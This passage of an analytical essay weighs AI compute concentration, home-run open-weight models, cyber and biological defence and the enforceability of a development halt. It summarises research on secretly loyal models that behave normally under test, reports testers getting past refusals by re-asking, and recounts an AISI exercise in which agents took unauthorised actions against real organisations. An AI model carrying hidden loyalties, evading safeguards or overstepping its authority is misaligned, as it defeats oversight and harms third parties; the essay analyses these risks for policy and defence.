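| Anthropic | Very few | Probably over 1 million |
| xAI | Most of what it used | 600,000 to 700,000 |

These five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. Power over AI is therefore a little more divided than the 71% suggests, because the cloud companies can refuse to serve a developer and the developer can move to another cloud. Users may become more concentrated, however. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of working compute. If they began with 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's total tripled, their share after t years would be

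20% × (4/3)^t

They would have about 40% after two and a half years and over 80% after five. Epoch AI calls this a naive illustration, and the trend would be very expensive to sustain. But Anthropic has already agreed to rent an entire xAI data centre with the computing power of about 300,000 H100s.

### What a home machine would need

The best open-weight model is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models*. At 4 bits (half a byte) per weight, its weights take up 1,400 gigabytes, compared with 500 for the trillion-weight model described earlier. Nvidia's top gaming card, the RTX 5090, has 32 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights would take 44 cards for Kimi and 16 for the smaller model.

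Compressing Kimi much further would damage it. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* describes the previous version, which is the same size. Moonshot already stores most of Kimi's weights at 4 bits but keeps some parts at higher precision, so the file is larger than 1,400 gigabytes. Running the model also takes memory for the text it is processing. Moonshot recommends at least 64 data-centre chips, mainly to serve many users. One user could probably manage with five green tinyboxes, which have 1,920 gigabytes of memory in total. At the price from earlier this year, they would cost $325,000.

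The machines would run Kimi faster than its size suggests. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* explains that the model consists largely of 896 "experts", groups of weights that specialise during training, and uses only 16 of them for each token. It therefore reads about 104 billion weights per token, or 52 gigabytes. Reading from memory usually limits the speed:

tokens per second ≤ memory speed / (weights used per token × bytes per weight)

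Each card in a green tinybox reads about 1.8 terabytes a second. If the cards work one after another, each on its own part of the model, a single answer can appear at up to 34 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read.

The cost per token depends on how busy the machines are. Producing one answer at a time, day and night for four years, they would generate 4.3 billion tokens at $76 per million before electricity. Moonshot charges $15 per million for Kimi K3's output. If the owner had enough different requests to keep all 20 cards busy, the cost would fall to about $4 per million. But a household that wanted 100,000 tokens a day would pay over $2,000 per million. Cloud companies can sell the same model cheaply because thousands of customers keep their chips busy.

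Smaller models are much more realistic to run on hardware people own at home. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has 180 billion weights, which take up 90 gigabytes at 4 bits and fit on four RTX 5090 gaming cards. Those cards would have cost about $10,000 at 2025 prices. Artificial Analysis gives the model a score of 320 on an index of general ability, compared with 341 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and about 323 for Anthropic's Fable 5, the best public model in June. By this measure, a well-off household could now own something close to the best AI that anyone could rent six months ago.

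Those prices have probably risen. Epoch AI found that renting a chip by the hour had become about 30% more expensive by May 2026. Memory makers also shifted production towards data centres in late 2025, and ordinary computer memory became much more expensive. A memory shortage especially hurts people who want to run AI at home, because memory is what their machines lack most.

### How far behind the open models are

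*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a closed model first matched its score. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights a month earlier, and the lag will keep growing until someone publishes a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average lag of four months in early 2026.

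Other tests show longer lags. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 on nine benchmarks, including two that developers could not have trained on, and put it about eight months behind the leading American models. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry puts the best open-weight model six to seven months behind in hacking.

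Kimi K3 did particularly badly at hacking when British and American government testers tried it in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached between 28 and 29. When tested on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, the best models ran their own code 20 times on average, and Kimi K3 never did. The testers had turned off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers could not have used all of that ability.

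Benchmark scores can also miss differences that people notice at work. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) found that Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on their chosen tests, but they preferred Fable for their daily work. They point out that developers can easily train a model on tasks that closely resemble a public benchmark.

For models that fit on a single gaming card, the lag was six to 12 months in 2025, according to Epoch AI. It warns that the lag may be longer in practice because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests. Small models have improved since. In August, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) called Qwen 3.8 27B "truly astonishing" after comparing it with models many times its size. At 4 bits per weight, it takes up less than 14 gigabytes, so it easily fits on one card.

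All these lags start from the day a company releases a closed model to the public. The leading companies use their newest models internally before selling them, so a household is further behind OpenAI's own researchers than behind its customers.

### How ability spreads from closed models to open ones

One reason the lag is so short is distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains a weaker one to produce similar answers. This costs much less than discovering good methods by trial and error, and it doesn't require a copy of the stronger model's weights.

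Distillation also moves ability from large models into ones small enough to run on a home computer. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek used answers from its large model R1 to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen with about 33 billion weights. In Epoch AI's data, that version scored 62% on a set of graduate-level science questions, while Alibaba's own version of the same size had scored 47% four months earlier. OpenAI's o1, the best model on the test at the time, scored 75%, so distillation had closed about half of the gap between Alibaba's version and o1.

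Distillation may also narrow the gap between countries. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much training compute as China, which should put its models some 13 months ahead, and that distillation recovers roughly half of that lead (summarised in Heffernan 2026, *United States vs China*). The estimate fits the measured lags fairly well, although Chinese developers also have good methods of their own. American critics have accused Moonshot of distilling American models, and China's embassy called the accusations entirely unfounded.

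Distillation trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, so the model can learn only what those outputs contain. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness at hacking. A likely reason is that closed models refuse to write attacks for ordinary customers, which leaves few good examples to copy. If so, safeguards on closed models also slow the spread of dangerous abilities to open-weight ones.

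People who run AI at home therefore still benefit from the rental market they want to escape. If OpenAI and Anthropic kept their best models for internal use, other developers would have nothing new to distil. Open-weight models would still improve, but probably more slowly, and even a household with an excellent machine would fall further behind.

Open-weight models have nonetheless been catching up with closed ones faster. Cloutier and colleagues divide recent AI into periods, each of which began when a company released a new kind of closed model. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, open-weight models took eight and a half months to match it. In the current period, that of AI agents, they took 4.8 months to pass Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and six months to pass OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Both companies had released better models by the time open-weight models caught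 up.

### What an equal share would give

If everyone had an equal share of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 400 people would share each one. With the 50 million or so that may exist now, that falls to about 160. Handing out the hardware itself would be pointless, because 1/400 of an H100 has 0.2 gigabytes of memory, enough for 400 million weights, and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has 450 times as many.

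Hotz estimates that a human brain does 20 petaflops. An H100 does about one petaflop with 16-bit numbers, so all the chips sold by the end of 2025 would equal about a million brains. Shared equally, they would give each person roughly 1/8,000 of an extra brain. Google, with a quarter of the chips, would have the equivalent of 250,000 brains. But estimates of the brain's computing power vary enormously. If a brain does only one petaflop, the chips would equal 20 million brains.

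Sharing access to data centres would give most people far more than dividing the machines equally. Kimi needs about 2 × 10¹¹ calculations per token, and an H100 does perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ a second in practice, enough for about 2,000 tokens. If everyone took turns on 20 million H100s, each person could have more than 400,000 tokens a day, worth about $6 at Moonshot's price. That is enough for long daily conversations or a modest amount of work by an agent. The true figure would be lower because memory often slows the chips down, and nobody could use them to train new models in the meantime.

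Many people already have access of this kind. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice as many as OpenAI's service for developers handled at the end of March. Artificial Analysis lists more than 20 offers to run GLM-5.3, another leading open-weight model. If one host cuts off a customer, the customer can switch to another, which gives much of the independence of a home machine without the expense. A government could still order every host in its territory to stop.

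The total is also growing much faster than Hotz forecast in 2023, when he expected compute to double every four years. It has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, it would grow nearly 120-fold in four years. The amount manufacturers add each quarter has grown more slowly since 2024, but it still doubles every nine months, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*.

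This weakens Hotz's case for a stable balance, which relies on slow growth, especially since most of the new chips have gone to companies that already had the most. Li found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026, so the owner of a home machine who bought nothing new lost more than three-quarters of their share. This capacity grew faster than raw compute because agents reread long texts and so benefit from the better memory and connections in Nvidia's newest chips, according to the Russian article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). On paper, one of those chips can do eight times as much of this work as an H200, the H100's successor, although a test with Kimi K3 reached only about half the predicted speed.

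### Ten copies against eight million

A household that spends $130,000 on two green tinyboxes gets about six petaflops in total, as much as six H100s. Google has the equivalent of five million H100s, over 800,000 times as much compute. If both ran the same trillion-weight model and the household could keep ten agents working, Google could keep about eight million working. Some 830,000 such households would together own as much compute as Google, but they would have spent $108 billion and would have to agree on how to use the compute.

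How much Google gains from the extra agents depends on the work. Some steps have to wait for the results of earlier ones, and extra agents can't speed those up. If a share s of a job has to be done in order and n agents can divide the rest perfectly, they finish it faster than one agent by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

| Share that must be done in order | Speed-up with 10 agents | With 8 million agents | Google's advantage |
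|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 times | 10 times | 1.9 times |
| 1% | 9.2 times | 100 times | 11 times |
| 0.1% | 9.9 times | 1,000 times | 101 times |

Google is therefore less than twice as fast as the household at a job with many steps that depend on one another, even with 800,000 times as much hardware. In practice its advantage could be smaller still, because agents spend time coordinating and repeat one another's mistakes. But the household can't take on every job that Google can. Ten agents would have needed over two years to write the operating system that Fable 5.2's 1,000 agents produced in eight days.

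Extra agents help much more when the search is for something rare. If each agent has a one-in-a-million chance of finding a new drug or a hidden software flaw, ten agents have a one-in-100,000 chance between them, and eight million are almost certain to succeed. When each agent's chance is one in three, ten agents already succeed 98% of the time, so adding millions more makes almost no difference.

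Extra copies of an AI stop adding power once something other than thinking limits the result. A company with a million AI chemists still has to wait for its laboratory to run the experiments, and a patient can use only so much medical advice. A tenant in a dispute with a landlord needs one competent legal adviser, and the landlord gains little from having a thousand. In ordinary matters like medical advice and tenancy disputes, a good home machine or a cheap AI subscription could noticeably even out power.

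Giving everyone a machine would do much less to even out power in contests where the larger side wins. A political campaign that can hold a million conversations at once has an advantage over one that can hold ten, however good the ten are. The same may be true in financial markets, where the fastest and best-informed traders profit at others' expense. An owner with many chips can also let each agent think for longer, which often improves the answer, so Google's copies could be better than the household's as well as more numerous.

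### When AI speeds up its own development

The largest owners can also use their agents to build a better model. The best evidence that this is happening is METR's estimate that AI has helped double the pace of progress at Anthropic, although the estimate covers only one company and tasks with clear instructions.

Faster progress makes the same lag matter more. Suppose a model's ability, measured by the length of task it can do, doubles every D months. A model that is L months behind then has a share of the leader's ability equal to

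2^(−L/D)

If open-weight models lag the leading models by four months, and the length of task that models can do doubles every four months, open-weight models can do tasks half as long as the leaders can. If the doubling time falls to two months with the same lag, they can do tasks only a quarter as long. The lag would have to shrink to two months to bring them back to half. Cloutier and colleagues found that open models have been catching up faster, so acceleration doesn't guarantee that the leaders will pull away.

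Money could help the leading companies stay ahead. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to Epoch AI. The company can spend this revenue on chips, use them to build better models, and earn more by selling access to those models. A household can't do the same because it doesn't earn enough from using AI to buy a data centre. Rival companies can, and competition among a few large ones may do more than household machines to stop any one of them from getting far ahead.

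### How a few people could use AI to seize a country

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, examines the most extreme abuse of such a lead. People who plan a coup have always needed others to carry it out, including soldiers, police and officials who might refuse or reveal the plan. AI could do that work instead. The paper describes three ways in which this could let a very small group, or even one person, take over a country, including an established democracy.

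A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey no one else. Each replacement might look like a way to save money, but together they would leave nobody to refuse an illegal order. The leaders of an AI company could secretly train a model to be loyal to them, and it could behave normally in tests and act on that loyalty only once it was running military robots or government computers. A few people in a company or government could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or designing weapons, and use it to gain power step by step.

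Household machines would do nothing about robot soldiers that obey only one person. They might help expose hidden loyalties, because anyone could examine an open-weight model, but outsiders could not examine the model that an army uses. Publishing weights could even spread hidden loyalties, because whoever trained a popular open-weight model could hide one in it, and millions of people would then run that model at home.

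Wider access helps most when the danger comes from a few people having AI that nobody else has. But open-weight models are about three months behind the best closed models, and a coup can be over in days, so wider access could come too late to prevent one. The lag is not a great danger now, because the models that companies released in the past three months don't enable anyone to overthrow a government. It would become one if a few months of progress ever produced a decisive new ability.

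Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that several independent groups get access to the strongest systems, that auditors check those systems for secret loyalties, and that governments buy AI for critical work from more than one company. The groups that most need access are probably those that can stop an abuse of power, such as parliaments, courts, opposition parties and the press. A few hundred institutions with that access could do more to prevent a coup than millions of people whose machines can run only older models.

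### What owners would still depend on

Someone with a machine at home needs model weights to run on it. Moonshot, Alibaba and Amazon publish theirs by choice, and they could stop if publishing became unprofitable or their governments forbade it. If they did, even a group of rich owners who bought an Exabox together would struggle to train models that kept up.

They would also need new chips. Nvidia's Blackwell chips provided about 73% of the world's capacity to run AI agents in mid-2026, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips. Tiny corp can make it easier to use another designer's chips, but it can't build a chip factory. A government that controlled the supply could withhold new chips and let existing machines age, without confiscating any.

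Electricity is a smaller obstacle for a household than for a large company. Five tinyboxes on ordinary American sockets could draw about seven kilowatts, nearly six times as much as an average American home, and cost about $10,000 a year to run. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough to power about 270,000 such sets of tinyboxes. A company of that size needs power stations and permits, so governments and local voters have some influence over it.

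Wide ownership of AI hardware would make it difficult for anyone to take AI away from everyone at once, because raiding 800,000 homes is much harder than giving an order to five companies. It would not make a household as powerful as Google, and no number of home computers would enable their owners to defeat an army. A government could still cut off the electricity or send police to take a machine, and even excellent legal objections drafted by an AI would help only if the police obeyed the courts.

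## Whether defenders keep up when many people hold powerful systems

If millions of people own machines that run powerful AI, some of them will use it to attack others. How much harm they do depends largely on how many attacks defenders can stop. There is some evidence on this from computer security, where criminals have begun using cheap AI on a large scale. There is much less evidence from biology, where a single successful attack could kill far more people.

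### A million holders or five

The numbers in this example are invented, but they show which assumptions matter. Suppose N people hold a powerful AI system, each has a chance p of trying to cause a catastrophe in any year, and defenders stop a share d of the attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is about

1 − e^(−N × p × (1 − d))

Suppose a million people hold powerful AI systems, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying to cause a catastrophe in any year. If nothing stops these attempts, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 63% a year. If defenders stop 99% of attempts, the chance falls to 1%. Suppose instead that five holders have all the powerful AI, and that each has a 1% chance of seizing power in any year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. In this example, spreading the systems is safer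 only if defenders stop more than about 95% of attempts.

The result is fragile. Each row below changes one thing about the case in which defenders stop 99% of attempts:

| Change | Yearly risk from many holders |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| There are 100 million holders | 63% |
| A new method of attack spreads, and defenders stop only half of attempts | 39% |
| Each attacker can try 100 times | 47% |

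Independence is the weakest assumption. Attackers copy one another, so a method that gets past one hospital's defences will soon work on other hospitals with the same software. The five dominant holders may not be independent either. They could keep one another in check, or one could strike because it feared another was about to.

The comparison also treats every catastrophe as equally bad. People can recover from stolen records and most power cuts, so they might accept a high yearly risk of those. They could not recover from a plague that killed nearly everyone, and perhaps not from a dictator with robot police. A 1% yearly risk of an irreversible catastrophe adds up to 39% over 50 years, and a 5% yearly risk adds up to 92%.

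Dominant holders would remain even if machines were handed out, since Google would still have vastly more compute than any household. The risk of a dominant holder seizing power and the risk of an attack by one of the many new holders then add up to about 6% a year. Spreading the systems lowers the total only if it cuts each dominant holder's chance of seizing power from 1% to below 0.8%. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is in effect a warning that ordinary defences won't stop enough attempts to misuse some future technology.

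### The attacks of autumn 2026

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers combine software that companies normally use to test their own defences with cheap open models, or with access to models bought from illegal resellers, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. Two of these testing tools, Artex and Cairn, are free to download. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* explains that such tools look for systems connected to the internet and rapidly try lists of weak passwords. Attackers can now find within minutes weaknesses that nobody had noticed for years.

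These attackers didn't need the best AI, because their targets had left so much exposed. It is mildly encouraging that ordinary precautions would stop many of the attacks. The NCSC's annual figures also show no surge before the autumn. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that the NCSC helped with 337 incidents in the year to August 2026, 80 of them nationally significant. TechRepublic's *‘A Call to Arms’ as UK Faces 50% Surge in Major Cyberattacks* (2025) put the previous year's total at 429, nearly half of them nationally significant. The two counts may use different definitions, but good open models were available for months before attacks surged, so easy-to-use tools may have mattered as much as the models.

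The rise has been steeper in Japan, where companies reported 2,094 data breaches between April and mid-October, compared with 1,256 in the whole previous fiscal year, according to *Double Trouble*, a Nippon.com article. They reported 830 in the first 16 days of October, at least seven times the daily rate of the spring. Mihoko Matsubara, a security strategist at the telecoms company NTT, said in October that nobody had confirmed the use of AI in the latest attacks, though it would not surprise her (*Una ola de ciberataques en Japón filtra millones de datos*, ABC Color, 2026). The figures are good evidence that attacks have increased, but they reveal little about the cause.

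Some of the Japanese reports may also stem from the same attack. The Straits Times' *Millions of personal records in Japan, South Korea exposed* reports that ransomware, which locks computers until the owner pays, hit one cloud provider and cut off 495 companies and local governments. A frozen-food distributor had to stop shipments to 1,200 business partners. When many organisations depend on one supplier, a failure in its defences can disrupt them all.

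Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the strongest models against better defences. It spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no planted way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra got through in all 12 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

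The test was easier than a real attack. AISI turned off the models' safeguards and some of Windows' protections, and no security staff were watching the network. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. But the NCSC's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves. The security company Irregular also tested models, using challenges based on real systems. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

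A criminal gang could easily afford 100 attempts, which would cost $16,800 at $168 each. Repetition also makes weaker models more dangerous than their average scores suggest. Kimi K3 got only about halfway through an older, easier test network on average, but UK AISI and CAISI report that it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. At that rate, an attacker who tried 20 times would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. However, the test network had no defenders, and a real company might notice the early failures and block later attempts.

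The autumn attacks leaked personal data and interrupted services, sometimes for days, but none was a catastrophe like the one in the example above. We also can't infer from them what share of attempts defenders stop, because most failed attempts go uncounted.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

Defenders can use the same AI to find flaws before attackers do, and in some cases to prove that a program has no flaws of a certain kind. Ordinary tests run a program on many inputs but cannot try them all. In a joint project with the company Theorem, Anthropic had Claude turn such tests into precise mathematical statements and prove them for every input within stated limits. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs reuse. A separate program checked the proofs. The work exposed a flaw in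 an image decoder that appears only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than two gigabytes of memory, so random tests would have been very unlikely to find it.

A proof covers only the properties someone thought to specify. Claude's proofs apply to certain properties of simple programs on one type of chip, in a simplified model of the Linux operating system. Metz explains in *Cyber Defence* that someone first has to write down how a program should behave, and designers can't foresee everything users will do with it. The underlying software may also have flaws. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on kirancodes.me, describes how a programmer tested a compression program that had a proof in the language Lean and found a memory error in Lean's own supporting code. Still, a proof can permanently rule out some attacks, including attacks by a much stronger AI, which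 testing can't do.

Defenders benefit from having the strongest model. Anthropic gave several of its models the source code of programs with 21 known flaws, without saying what the flaws were. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026). The newer models may have remembered some of the flaws from their training. But on the nine flaws that no model recognised, these models found none, one and five respectively, so the newer ones still did better.

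Another result from the same tests favours defenders even when attackers have an equally good model. Claude Mythos 5 found 11 of the 21 flaws by reviewing the code alone, but 20 when the researchers told it which rule the code was supposed to obey. A program's makers usually know its rules better than outsiders do, although attackers can work out many of them from open-source code.

Fixing flaws is much slower than finding them. Anthropic (2026) reports that by 2 November, Claude had flagged 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software. The company had reported 5,087 of them to the programs' maintainers, who had fixed 629, or about 12%. Outside security firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers chose not to fix.

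Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck found only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public record and thinks the Glasswing programme is overwhelming maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, examined 34 of the reports he received and found that 19 were not security flaws. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco don't publish the flaws they find and quietly fix in their own software, so the counts miss some of the benefit.

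More money and staff could speed up repairs. IBM and Red Hat have announced a $5 billion project with 20,000 engineers to find flaws in open-source software and distribute tested fixes, according to TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk*. But a fix helps only organisations that install it. In 2025, the NCSC forecast that by 2027 there would almost certainly be a divide between systems that keep pace with AI and a large proportion that don't. A big bank may therefore become harder to attack while a small hospital becomes easier to attack, and people with AI at home could target the hospital.

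### Why biology is harder to defend

AI can explain a laboratory procedure, but a person still has to carry it out. In December 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reported that AI was already helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that would previously have been beyond them.

In the summer of 2025, the non-profit Active Site ran a controlled trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of biology tasks, some with AI and some with only the internet. About 5% of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those without. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. The researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the range of uncertainty included both no benefit and a doubling.

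That trial is only weak reassurance now, because it tested models from mid-2025 and AI has improved greatly since. Better answers from AI may still not help much with a task that depends on hands-on skill. Would-be attackers also need materials and equipment, so governments can still check what suppliers sell and to whom, even if everyone has AI at home.

If a biological attack succeeded, vaccines would probably come too late for many people. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes Covid-19 in January 2020, and Moderna designed a vaccine within days. But no Western country approved a fully tested vaccine until Britain did in December, and factories then had to make billions of doses. AI could shorten the design stage further, but trials, manufacture and vaccination take most of the time.

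Detection also takes time. If cases double every five days, an outbreak that doctors notice a month late will have grown 64-fold. People may spread a disease before they feel ill, and the first patients may seem to have a common illness. The attacker can prepare in secret for as long as necessary, while work on a specific vaccine can't start until somebody has identified the disease.

Computer defenders are better off in this respect because a software company can send a fix to millions of machines overnight, and most damaged systems can be rebuilt from backups. The closest equivalents in biology are measures such as masks and ventilation, because they work against diseases nobody has seen before, but someone has to pay for them years in advance. Until they are in place, defenders would probably stop a much smaller share of biological attacks than the 99% in the example, and the deaths would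 be irreversible. This makes biology the strongest reason not to give everyone an unrestricted expert system, even if computer security holds up well.

### When no provider can say no

A company that rents out AI can refuse a dangerous request, watch for suspicious behaviour, ban a customer or withdraw the model. Each of these safeguards can fail. OpenAI reports that, in its own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden help with hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each new wording had an 8.5% chance of working, independently of the others, someone who tried ten wordings would have a 59% chance of at least one success. The other safeguards matter because they limit the number of attempts. OpenAI, for example, sets stricter limits for accounts that it considers risky and watches them across several conversations.

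Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine can retry a refused request as often as they like. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, and that the testers got past this by asking again a few times. The owner can also train the model to stop refusing, and the developer can no longer monitor users or withdraw the model. A cloud company that rents out chips can still investigate and cut off a customer who uses an open-weight model for crime, but someone who runs the model at home has no cloud provider to do this.

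Developers can try to build a safeguard into the weights by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model can provide less of it, whoever runs it. In October 2026, AISI found that this worked well for open-weight models of proteins and did little harm to their other abilities. However, the owner may be able to undo the safeguard by training the model further on the missing material.

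Some of the million holders in the example would never intend to attack anyone, but they could still cause harm by accident. In July, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with several models. It reported that in ten of those runs, an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people or organisations. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving the network and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but a family is unlikely to have anyone watching for this. The agents were taking a hacking test, so the same rate wouldn't apply to someone who uses AI to plan a holiday.

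Leaving AI with providers doesn't keep it from criminals either, as the illegal resellers show. States can also do more with open weights than households can. Russian hackers are retraining open models to suit their needs, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*.

Private hardware also helps some defenders. A hospital with its own hardware can search its software for flaws without sending the code to an American company, and no foreign government can cut off its access halfway through. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, which never got its promised access to Mythos Preview, could have used a weaker open model in the meantime.

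### How much time the lag gives defenders

AISI's measurements put open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking. AISI regards this gap as time for defenders who have the stronger models to prepare. Haigh expects open models to match Astra's hacking abilities during 2027.

The lag helps defenders considerably while AI is improving quickly. In February, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks the best models reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, defenders with the best model can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as those attackers can handle with the best open model.

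That advantage helps only if defenders finish repairs in time. The security company Tuskira estimates that three to five months pass between a private report of a flaw in open-source software and companies installing the fix, according to Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026). If defenders start on the day a closed model comes out, they could finish anywhere from four months before open models catch up to one month after. Most defenders won't start that day, and the backlog of unfixed flaws makes the wait longer. In the spring, Claude Mythos Preview was finding about 25 confirmed flaws a day, while maintainers were visibly fixing one or two.

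Defenders would have more time if attackers were limited to one gaming card. In 2025, the best models that fit on such a card were six to 12 months behind the frontier, which would leave defenders one to nine months after the repairs. But a serious criminal gang could buy more cards or rent a stronger open model. Giving selected defenders a model before its public release, as Anthropic tried to do with Project Glasswing, allows more time to protect everyone who relies on them.

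Organisations that control their own systems can make good use of a short window. AISI reports that in a two-week exercise, its staff used several leading models to search a test copy of its research platform for faults and fixed several real ones. The NCSC now advises organisations to install fixes within hours and to take systems offline if they can't be monitored or repaired. A factory that depends on a 20-year-old control system can't easily do either.

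In biology, a lead of four to seven months is shorter than the 11 months it took to get the first Covid-19 vaccine approved in Britain. Stronger AI could help defenders design vaccines and tests during that time, but it would give them little protection unless they had already built the factories, stockpiles and detection systems.

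## Whether a halt could be enforced, and who would hold the hardware under one

If defenders can't keep up once many people hold powerful AI, governments could try to stop anyone from building the most dangerous systems. A halt works only if everyone able to build a superintelligence holds back, so it gets harder as the number of capable builders grows.

### Why the number of builders matters

Suppose each capable builder has a 5% chance of deciding to launch a superintelligence, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n builders launches is then

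1 − 0.95ⁿ

which is 23% for five builders and over 99% for a hundred. None of them needs to be reckless. Each may have studied the danger honestly, but their estimates will differ, and the builder who underestimates it most will decide for everyone. In 2016, Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse.

Builders could remove most of this risk by deciding together. If five builders agreed to launch only when at least three were in favour, the chance of a launch would fall from 23% to about 0.1%. Requiring everyone's consent would lower it further, but one builder who exaggerated the danger could then block a safe launch for ever. Real builders don't decide independently, because they read the same research and watch one another. This makes a hundred builders less dangerous than the formula suggests, but it also makes a vote less protective, since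 all the voters may trust the same faulty test.

### Would a rival build it anyway?

Critics of a halt argue that a country which stops will hand the lead to another. When Sanders proposed halting data centre construction in March 2026, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, quoted in Reason (2026), called Sanders's bill the "Hand China the Lead on AI Act". Some Democrats also objected, and Senator John Fetterman described the idea as "China First".

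Some supporters of a halt accept part of this. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. They conclude that a halt has to be worldwide.

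Roussel and colleagues question whether countries really gain by racing. In their model of two countries, the best choice between racing and pausing depends on four variables:

- The capability gap is how far the leader is ahead.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, if losing the race costs nothing, to 1, if the winner takes everything.
- The cost of losing control, C, is relative to the benefit of winning safely, which counts as 1.
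- Technological uncertainty, σ, is how unsure the countries are about whether they can build superintelligence, and so how much luck affects who wins.

A country that races moves faster but runs a 15% risk of losing control if it wins, which would hurt both countries. The model has four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | What the countries do | When it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Both fear losing control so much that racing isn't worth it |
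| Trust | Each pauses if it expects the other to | Both prefer a joint pause but fear that the other will cheat |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the other races | The country behind sees a chance to overtake |
| Preemption | Both race | Both fear losing the race more than losing control |

If the two countries are level, a country does better to pause alongside a pausing rival when

C ≥ W × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) / 0.3 − 1

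With W at 1 and σ at 0.2, the countries are in Preemption when C is below 0.76, in Trust when it is between 0.76 and about 2.2, and in Safe Harmony above that, where pausing is better even if the rival races. If losing the race matters less, so that W is 0.7, the lower threshold falls to 0.23. If the countries are surer of how the race will go, so that σ is 0.1 and W is still 1, the lower threshold rises to 1.6.

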